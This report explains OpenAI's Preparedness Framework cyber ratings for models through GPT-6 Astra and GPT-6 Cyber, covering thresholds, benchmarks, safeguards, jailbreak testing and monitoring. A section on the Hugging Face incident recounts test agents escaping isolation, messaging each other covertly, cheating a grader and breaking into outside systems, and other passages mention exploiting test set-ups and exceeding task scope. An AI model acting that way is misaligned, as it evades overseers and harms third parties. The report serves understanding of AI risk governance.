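# GPT-6 Cyber's "Critical" cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

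## What the Preparedness Framework means by "High" and "Critical"

GPT-6 Cyber is an AI model for security research that OpenAI released on 5 November 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "Critical", the top level of its Preparedness Framework and one level above the "High" rating of the previous specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the general model that OpenAI tuned to make GPT-6 Cyber, received the same "Critical" rating in September 2026.

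The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's published set of rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Such rules are difficult to apply to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need the same skills. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, presents the model as a way to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes for them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have access at first, because of concern that malicious users could greatly strengthen their attacks with it.

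The definitions rely mainly on four terms, which a web browser can illustrate. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break the browser's security, such as a mistake in how it handles a certain kind of malformed page. The flaw is a zero-day if the browser's maintainers do not know about it, so that no fix exists. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw, such as a page that lets a stranger run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it. The browser is a hardened target if it is the current release with its defences switched on. One of these defences is the sandbox, a walled-off area where the browser runs code from web pages so that a fault there does not reach the rest of the machine.

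A developer's test build that lacks some of those defences is much easier to exploit. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model on its tests, ratings and safeguards, describes an example. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a browser, the model first succeeded against a build that experts later found lacked some production defences. It needed more hours to make its exploit work on the official release.

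### The two thresholds

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It includes a capability only if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far more harm than a ransomware attack on one firm would cause.

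Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented pathways.

For cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. OpenAI names two ways a model could do this: automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

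A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to use tools, with no human intervention, to find zero-days and build working exploits of "all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets, given only a "high level desired goal".

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The model automates the work; the text does not exclude human help | Route one: no human intervention. Route two: a person supplies a goal and nothing else |
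| Targets | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations; no stated hardness for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Hardened on both routes; on route one, also real-world critical systems |
| Breadth | Enough to remove a bottleneck to scale | Route one: every severity level, "many" systems. Route two: no stated number |
| Novelty | None required | Zero-days on route one, novel strategies on route two |
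| How the routes combine | Examples ("including by") | Alternatives; either is enough |

The routes to High are only examples, so OpenAI could rate a model High for removing a bottleneck that nobody thought of in 2025. A model that automatically found and exploited useful flaws in old, neglected software would also plausibly qualify as High, but the definition of Critical excludes that case.

OpenAI does not put a number on "many" in the first route. On a strict reading, one spectacular exploit against one browser is not enough, and whether a handful of successes against different systems would be enough is debatable. The second route does not include the word, so a model could meet it on narrower evidence. The two routes also require different skills. The first requires finding flaws and writing exploits for them, as a vulnerability researcher does. The second requires running a whole attack,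 in which an exploit is one step among several, and the attacker has to plan, chain the steps together and adapt when a defence holds. A model could be very good at one of these jobs and mediocre at the other.

OpenAI says it fears new methods of attack because they are scarce and unpredictable. It says it also fears a single actor having working exploits for everything, because that actor could get into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

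OpenAI has also described both levels in plainer words, which do not quite match the formal definitions. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) defines High as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The first ability comes close to Critical, which differs almost only in requiring exploits for more systems and no human involvement. The second is less demanding than the formal definition of High, because a model can help an intruder without being able to automate the intrusion.

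OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended products and work out how to use them, all "without a person guiding each step". This is less strict than the formal condition, "without human intervention". A model that needed an expert to step in twice over several days would fail the formal condition but arguably meet the less strict one.

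*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, found the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also pointed out a gap below both thresholds, since a definition built on the word "automating" could miss a model that enormously increases what human attackers can do long before it automates anything. The complaint about High still seems fair, but within seventeen months of publishing the Critical definition, OpenAI found that a model met it.

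### Ability, not willingness

The rating measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. OpenAI's rule is to test with the highest-capability settings, the best supporting software then available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This may require making a separate variant that customers never use. A model that refuses every request for an exploit can therefore still be rated Critical. The rating does not estimate how often people will misuse the model or how often it will overstep on its own.

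A more capable model can also be better behaved. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra was far more likely than the earlier flagship GPT-5.6 Sol to keep to its authorized scope, meaning the systems and actions that the person in charge of a task has permitted. Astra still had the higher rating. OpenAI considers willingness and likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

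OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework prescribes test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

### How OpenAI reaches a rating

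OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability level in question. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has reached the level, find that it has not, or call for a "deep dive", which may include attack trials by human experts, consultations and evaluations by outside organisations. No single score determines the finding, because the framework provides for "holistic judgment" over all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

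The room for judgement varies by field. In the biology section of its card for Astra, OpenAI gives provisional cutoff scores for Critical. One test asks the model to predict which variants of a virus's outer shell will package successfully. The cutoff was a rank correlation of 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. The cybersecurity section gives no cutoff. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold based on public and private benchmarks, long expert-supervised trials and outside testing. It also discounted a perfect score on one benchmark because the model seemed to remember some of the historical flaws. That was sensible, but it means that outsiders cannot derive the rating by applying a published rule to the results.

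The advisory group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership. No one outside the company has a veto. OpenAI brings in third parties to test capabilities if it deems that a release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible".

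The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that OpenAI is "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity. With this wording, OpenAI commits to the safeguards for that level but leaves open whether the models can do everything in its definition.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. Early results were too strong for OpenAI to place the model safely below the Critical threshold, but testing was not finished and had not yet established that Astra reached it. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more evaluations and wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold.

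The framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the findings for its advisory group, but that conclusion still has consequences. OpenAI committed in 2025 to start work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination. Its rules for Critical models also cover models that it forecasts will become Critical. Doubt was therefore enough in August for the company to pause internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

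### What each level requires

If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse by people who intend harm before it releases the model to customers. Before using the model on a large scale internally, the company must have safeguards against misalignment, which here means harmful or unauthorized action that no user asked for. It must also protect the model with security controls, such as strict access limits, multi-factor authentication and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders.

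Cybersecurity is the only one of the three categories with that condition on internal use at the High level. OpenAI's reason is that a model that can get past sandboxes or monitoring software and act on its own for long periods could disable the company's means of tracking every other risk.

Staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, to show that the safeguards are sufficient. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. For misalignment, it can argue that the model cannot act alone for long enough, that its values or its obedience to instructions rule out the harm, that human and automated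 oversight would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions and connections to do damage. Not all of these claims need to hold, as long as one or more of them covers every plausible path to severe harm.

The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes. It may consider what other companies have released. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI can lower its requirements, but only if it judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the competitor.

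A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse by the time it is released, but a model rated Critical needs sufficient safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. A model that can break into hardened systems without help is already dangerous on the company's own computers, because someone could steal it or it could cause harm through its own actions.

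Under the framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI specifies a standard. The general rule about development separately requires protections that work. The 2025 document contains no Critical standard, and its appendix of example safeguards and tests covers only High models. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Whether it kept to these terms in 2026 depends on what it specified and when, which has to be established from the record of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber.

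### From risk scores to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. It called for OpenAI to score each model twice in each category, first without mitigations, using versions tailored to the misuse in question, and then with mitigations in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its second score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. In cybersecurity, medium meant a model that, for example, more than doubled an operator's speed at key attack tasks.

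OpenAI described a hypothetical case of critical cyber risk. Staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach the critical level within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, and training stops until mitigations can hold the risk at high. An outside audit confirms the result before further development takes the model past the critical threshold. OpenAI assumes that qualified auditors can be found.

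In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in operating the framework. It also dropped the second score, which came from running the capability tests again on the safeguarded model. Its change log calls that practice "flawed". A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, but OpenAI can learn little from that score about what a patient attacker could do, and nothing about monitoring or the vetting of customers. OpenAI replaced the score with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

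The change matters for a product like GPT-6 Cyber because a specialist model for exploit work is useful only if approved customers can use its abilities. Under the 2023 rules, the second test, if run from such a customer's account, would presumably have produced a score close to the first. OpenAI mentioned restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, but did not explain how that would lower a test score. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI can cite vetted access as one reason to judge the remaining risk small enough.

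OpenAI gave up a definite limit. A model could exceed "Medium or below", even though OpenAI set that limit and did the measuring, but "sufficiently minimize" sets no numerical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised the same objection to the safeguards against misuse at High. It approved of their direction but found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

The definition of Critical changed less. In 2023 the first route required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no finite set of tests could have demonstrated. The 2025 wording covers "many" hardened critical systems, a narrower range of harder targets, and can be tested against evidence. OpenAI did not fully revise the explanation beside the definition, which still refers to exploits for "all software". The wording of the second route is the same in both versions.

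The 2023 definition of High makes that second route easier to understand. A model could reach High by carrying out an operation from a detailed strategy supplied by a person, and it reached Critical if it needed only the goal. The 2025 definition of High no longer mentions a detailed strategy, which was the clearest statement of the difference between the two levels.

OpenAI promised in 2025 to review the framework at least once a year. In a separate document published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across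 training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. The rewrite followed the finding about Astra and a breach in which another unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so both Critical ratings rest on the April 2025 definitions.

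## The models rated "High", December 2025 to August 2026

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach High in cybersecurity. It said it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach" that level, and cited a rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming work, in November. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had rated the model below High but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

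Capture the flag is a hacking exercise in which the player breaks a deliberately flawed program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common attack tools and sets it public challenges, such as attacking a web application, taking apart a compiled program or breaking faulty cryptography. In the version OpenAI described in February 2026, a challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded, so the score reflects a model's best work more than its usual work. The exercise is a fair test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw, but a poor test of whether it could attack a company, because the route to the flag is laid out in advance and the model does not have to plan a campaign or adapt to defenders.

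In an interview for Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the growing risk mainly to models' ability to work for long periods. He also thought the brute-force attacks this made possible would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment.

OpenAI planned to train its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, monitor its products for suspicious activity, have outside experts attack the safeguards, and give vetted defenders access to stronger capabilities. It conceded that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely hampering defensive work.

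### GPT-5.3-Codex: High by precaution

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states this explicitly, although some secondary reports name GPT-5.6-Cyber, which came out six months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026), but according to the card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. It could not rule that out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

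OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. It tested the first skill with capture-the-flag challenges. It tested the second with its own Cyber Range, simulated networks that the model has to attack in several steps, and the third with CVE-Bench, a public collection of real flaws in web applications. A model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but OpenAI did not consider passing them sufficient proof.

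GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three evaluations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The two models did equally well at capture the flag, and the new one scored 90% on CVE-Bench against 87%, a small gap between a model below High and one treated as High. The large gain came on the Cyber Range, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor solved 8. But one success in sixteen attempts was enough for a pass, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security lab, also ran the model on CyScenarioBench, a harder set of multi-stage operations, and it solved none of them. Given these results, the High rating seems precautionary.

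In two of the Cyber Range scenarios, the model first succeeded by exploiting an oversight in OpenAI's test set-up that exposed secrets. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model solved one scenario as intended. In the other, it kept trying similar shortcuts and failed. OpenAI rightly treated these episodes as signs of skill, but they also showed that a model under test might attack the test itself.

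The safeguards had several layers:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or writing malware for use against other people's systems.
- One automated classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judged how dangerous they were. OpenAI could then send risky requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.
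- OpenAI tracked risk by account, and could warn, restrict or ban a user.
- Users who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Other logged-in users had the advanced capabilities by default.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. Hired testers spent 3,526 hours attacking it and found 132 cases it failed to block and six universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

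OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would still monitor the accounts of users who found one, and that it could fix those that became public. The first argument is the weakest given the testers' results, since OpenAI noted that the more skilled groups got past the safeguards faster.

OpenAI relied on after-the-fact monitoring for its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that this monitoring "does not protect against harm" and would not satisfy the framework as a safeguard for internal use. It argued that the framework was intended to require such safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and said it had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

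### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the first specialist models

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from March 2026, High as a precaution, again writing that it could not be certain the model had the abilities in the definition. GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and solved one fewer Cyber Range scenario, 11 of 15. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, so GPT-5.4 may have been better at long operations than OpenAI's own tests suggested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* listed the safeguards as expanded monitoring, trusted access, and the blocking of riskier requests on services where OpenAI does not retain customers' data.

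The specialist models grew out of the trusted-access programme. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI announced in April that a narrow group of vetted users could request a more permissive tier of model. By the summer the line included GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) names it as the predecessor of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too much of their work.

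OpenAI also treated the general-purpose GPT-5.5 Thinking as High. On 5 May it did the same for a fast everyday model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). High was becoming the normal rating for a new OpenAI model, so it was more informative to ask how far each one was from Critical.

### GPT-5.6 and the case against Critical

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and published the full system card on 9 July 2026. In the card, OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" all three as High, but it also stated that Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold" and that tests of Sol were important evidence of High capability. This was in substance a finding, and OpenAI no longer presented the rating as a precaution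 against uncertainty.

Sol scored 96.7% on capture-the-flag challenges. This score is not comparable with the 27% and 76% from 2025, because OpenAI had replaced the old challenges, most of which had become too easy, with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. Since Sol solved nearly all of the harder set, this kind of test is no longer difficult enough to measure its ability.

OpenAI tested whether Sol was Critical with an internal evaluation called VulnLMP. Sol received the source code of widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and could pursue many lines of research at once over several days. A separate system checked any claimed success, so that a crash alone would not count as an exploit. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over the program, but it never produced a complete working exploit or any other result that the checks confirmed as Critical.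 OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's judgement. Sol could search widely, but it was poor at deciding which leads deserved deep work and at turning a crash into something useful to an attacker. Terra and Luna were weaker on other tests, so OpenAI ruled out Critical for them without a separate trial.

Outside testers found much the same limits. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. It solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. Some of the flaws it found affected widely used systems, though GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside and told to attack. Such networks are much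 less protected than the hardened targets in the Critical definition.

OpenAI added classifiers that read Sol's and Terra's internal activity while they generate an answer and can stop the answer midway. It reported that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also blocked some harmless requests, which users could retry on a weaker model. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

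Most of this protection was against misuse. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it described the rate as low.

### The Hugging Face incident

The day before OpenAI published that card, models in one of its tests had broken out of an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to turn known software flaws into working exploits and retrieve a flag. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers that protect its public products to measure the models' full ability.

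Two models took part in the breach that followed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. On 26 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reporting that the prototype was about the same size as Sol and did most of the damage.

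Many copies of the models were working on separate tasks as agents, programs that take actions on a computer on their own. They were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began to share discoveries. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that were stuck started looking for solutions outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find them.

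Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says they also gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and accessed credentials for several internal services, limited private data, and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform or the software it distributes.

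None of this improved the agents' test scores. Most of them had already got the flag by cheating, and OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they got it. They assumed the grader would check because they had read about the public version.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the breach. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct what happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

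OpenAI found out four days later. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its systems led staff to the ExploitGym test, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. By then agents had also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. One of the models active on that cluster on 19 July was from the same family as Astra, although OpenAI has said Astra itself was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

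There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the people in charge of the response understood that the agents were cooperating.

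OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and had shut down the research model by 25 July. The longer-lasting changes were to how it tests and trains models:

- It is moving code written by models into more isolated environments, with tighter limits on internet access.
- It now monitors the written reasoning of any model as capable as Sol or better whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation.
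- For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It is training models to stop safely, or ask for clarification, when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and the next one may look different. The more basic failure was that its reasoning monitors did not run on these tests. In February the company recognised that internal use of a High model could become dangerous, but five months later it was still running such models with less protection internally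 than externally.

The incident does not clearly contradict Sol's rating. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the research model's agents had already worked out, and when it tried to go further, Hugging Face's controls denied it access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. The research model is harder to rate, and OpenAI's August account assigns it no Preparedness rating. Its agents found unknown flaws in live systems and carried out an attack without human direction, which comes close to OpenAI's second route to Critical. But they pooled the work of many separate runs, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face counted as a hardened target. The company later tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

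### Why GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed at High

On 10 August, less than three weeks after disclosing its part in the breach, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved defenders. It had trained this version of Sol to find unknown flaws, develop exploits and refuse fewer risky requests from security professionals. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the new model completed 95.0%, while Sol completed 1.5%.

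Both models still had the same rating because OpenAI rates models on capability, not on how often they refuse requests. Training a model to refuse fewer requests makes it more useful to customers and more dangerous if misused, but doesn't necessarily make it better at writing exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have needed a large gain in skill to reach Critical.

OpenAI reported mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which OpenAI now ran in a more secure environment with strict monitoring. It was also better at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging their severity. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. It also did worse than Sol on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test that leaves more of a browser's defences switched on, although the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed both models twice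 as many steps.

This time OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the model reached High and fell short of Critical, so the rating was a finding. It explained in one sentence that the model had improved on some tasks it was trained for, but not by enough to reach Critical. OpenAI promised to publish a system card with further evaluations later. Until then, the most detailed evidence was Sol's failure in July to produce a complete exploit against hardened software and the modest gap between the two models.

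Some results in the same announcement cast some doubt on the rating. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It also reported three critical flaws in a popular database, at least five in a mobile operating system, and, in the core of another operating system, more than 400 that could give an attacker greater privileges. These are several important, hardened systems, but finding a flaw falls short of building a working exploit. Together, the two Chrome flaws defeated an inner layer of protection but not the browser's outer sandbox. OpenAI also said its researchers used the model and validated the Chrome findings, which is different from a model working without human intervention.

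The safeguards for GPT-5.6-Cyber relied less on refusals and more on knowing who was using it. OpenAI checked applicants' identities, required legal assurances about their work, and monitored what they did. From 1 September it also required individual users to sign in with hardware security keys. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also had to consider that the model might exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. It therefore urged customers to use a review mode that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, and advised them to keep the model away from production systems and the open internet.

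## How GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated "Critical"

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of strong results in internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and published that conclusion the next day. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI wrote that Astra meets the threshold. On 3 September, it released the model to a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users and developers access within days.

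The rating describes what Astra can do without its production safeguards. The version that customers received in September refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is usable. On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models to the GPT-6 family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High rather than Critical.

OpenAI replaced most of its cybersecurity tests to assess Astra. It retired capture the flag and CVE-Bench because they had become too easy. It also retired VulnLMP, the trial on hardened software in which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to produce a complete exploit in July. The replacements were four public benchmarks, two internal ones, long trials under expert supervision, and outside testing by Irregular. OpenAI has therefore published no comparison of the two models on VulnLMP, the test that kept Sol below Critical. It describes Astra's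 trials on hardened software in some detail but reports no attempt by Sol on the same targets.

### Exploits for known flaws

Much of the automated testing starts from a known flaw. The Critical definition also requires a model to find flaws itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol had struggled mainly with turning them into exploits, so these benchmarks test its weaker skill.

One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome, Edge and related browsers that runs code from web pages. The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, but no example of an attack. *ExploitBench* divides exploitation into 16 steps, because a simple pass or fail would not show where a model gets stuck. The easiest step is to make V8 run the faulty lines. Later the model has to cause a crash, gain control over memory inside V8's sandbox,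 extend that control beyond the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. Software checks each step, mostly against random values that the model cannot know in advance, so the model gets no credit for merely claiming success.

V8 is a reasonable stand-in for a hardened target because the tests use ordinary release builds with their defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws. In May, GPT-5.5 was the only one of eight publicly available models that managed to run its own code, and it did so on one flaw. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws.

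Astra scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, so Astra succeeded at least once on all 41 tasks. It did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score, since Astra could have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from memory, and used that instead. This would help an attacker whose victim ran old software, but it is much weaker evidence that Astra can exploit an unfamiliar flaw. The test also runs V8 without the rest of the browser, so a perfect score does not show that Astra can escape the browser's outer sandbox.

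OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the launch announcement that a 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. That puts Astra's score at a little over three times Sol's, down from about seven.

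Contamination probably does not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer test covers official Chrome releases as well as standalone V8, and some of the flaws it includes may not allow an attacker to run code at all. The scoring also seems stricter. The older test counts the best of five attempts, whereas OpenAI presumably averaged repeated attempts on the newer one, since 39.0% of 20 is not a whole number. During these runs, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits, although the task was only to exploit known flaws.

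*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, covers more kinds of software, with flaws taken from everyday programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. Each challenge supplies an input that triggers a flaw, and the model has to develop it into an exploit that runs code without authorization. OpenAI used an updated edition that has 869 challenges, 29 fewer than the original, and keeps the test environment offline throughout each run.

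A model has to pass two checks. It must first retrieve a freshly generated flag that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. A second AI agent then examines the attempt to confirm that the model exploited the assigned flaw rather than taking a shortcut. OpenAI's July runs lacked this second check. With both checks in place and the usual six-hour limit removed, Astra solved 42.4% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. Astra's gain is solid, but the result is a poor guide to performance against hardened targets. Wang and colleagues found that standard defences substantially lowered models' success rates, and OpenAI's overall figure does not separate challenges with those defences from those without.

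### Finding flaws and reading compiled programs

SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's equivalent. Astra scored 85.4% on the benchmark's 183 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%, the smallest gap on any of the public benchmarks. Sol was already good at finding flaws, so there was less room to improve. OpenAI had found that the public grader often misidentified a flaw's cause, so it added an agent to audit each solution.

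SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. This matters because much commercial software, and nearly all malware, comes only in compiled form. According to DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for the benchmark, so that models could not recognise them from training. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. A model must meet six objectives to solve a version. Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

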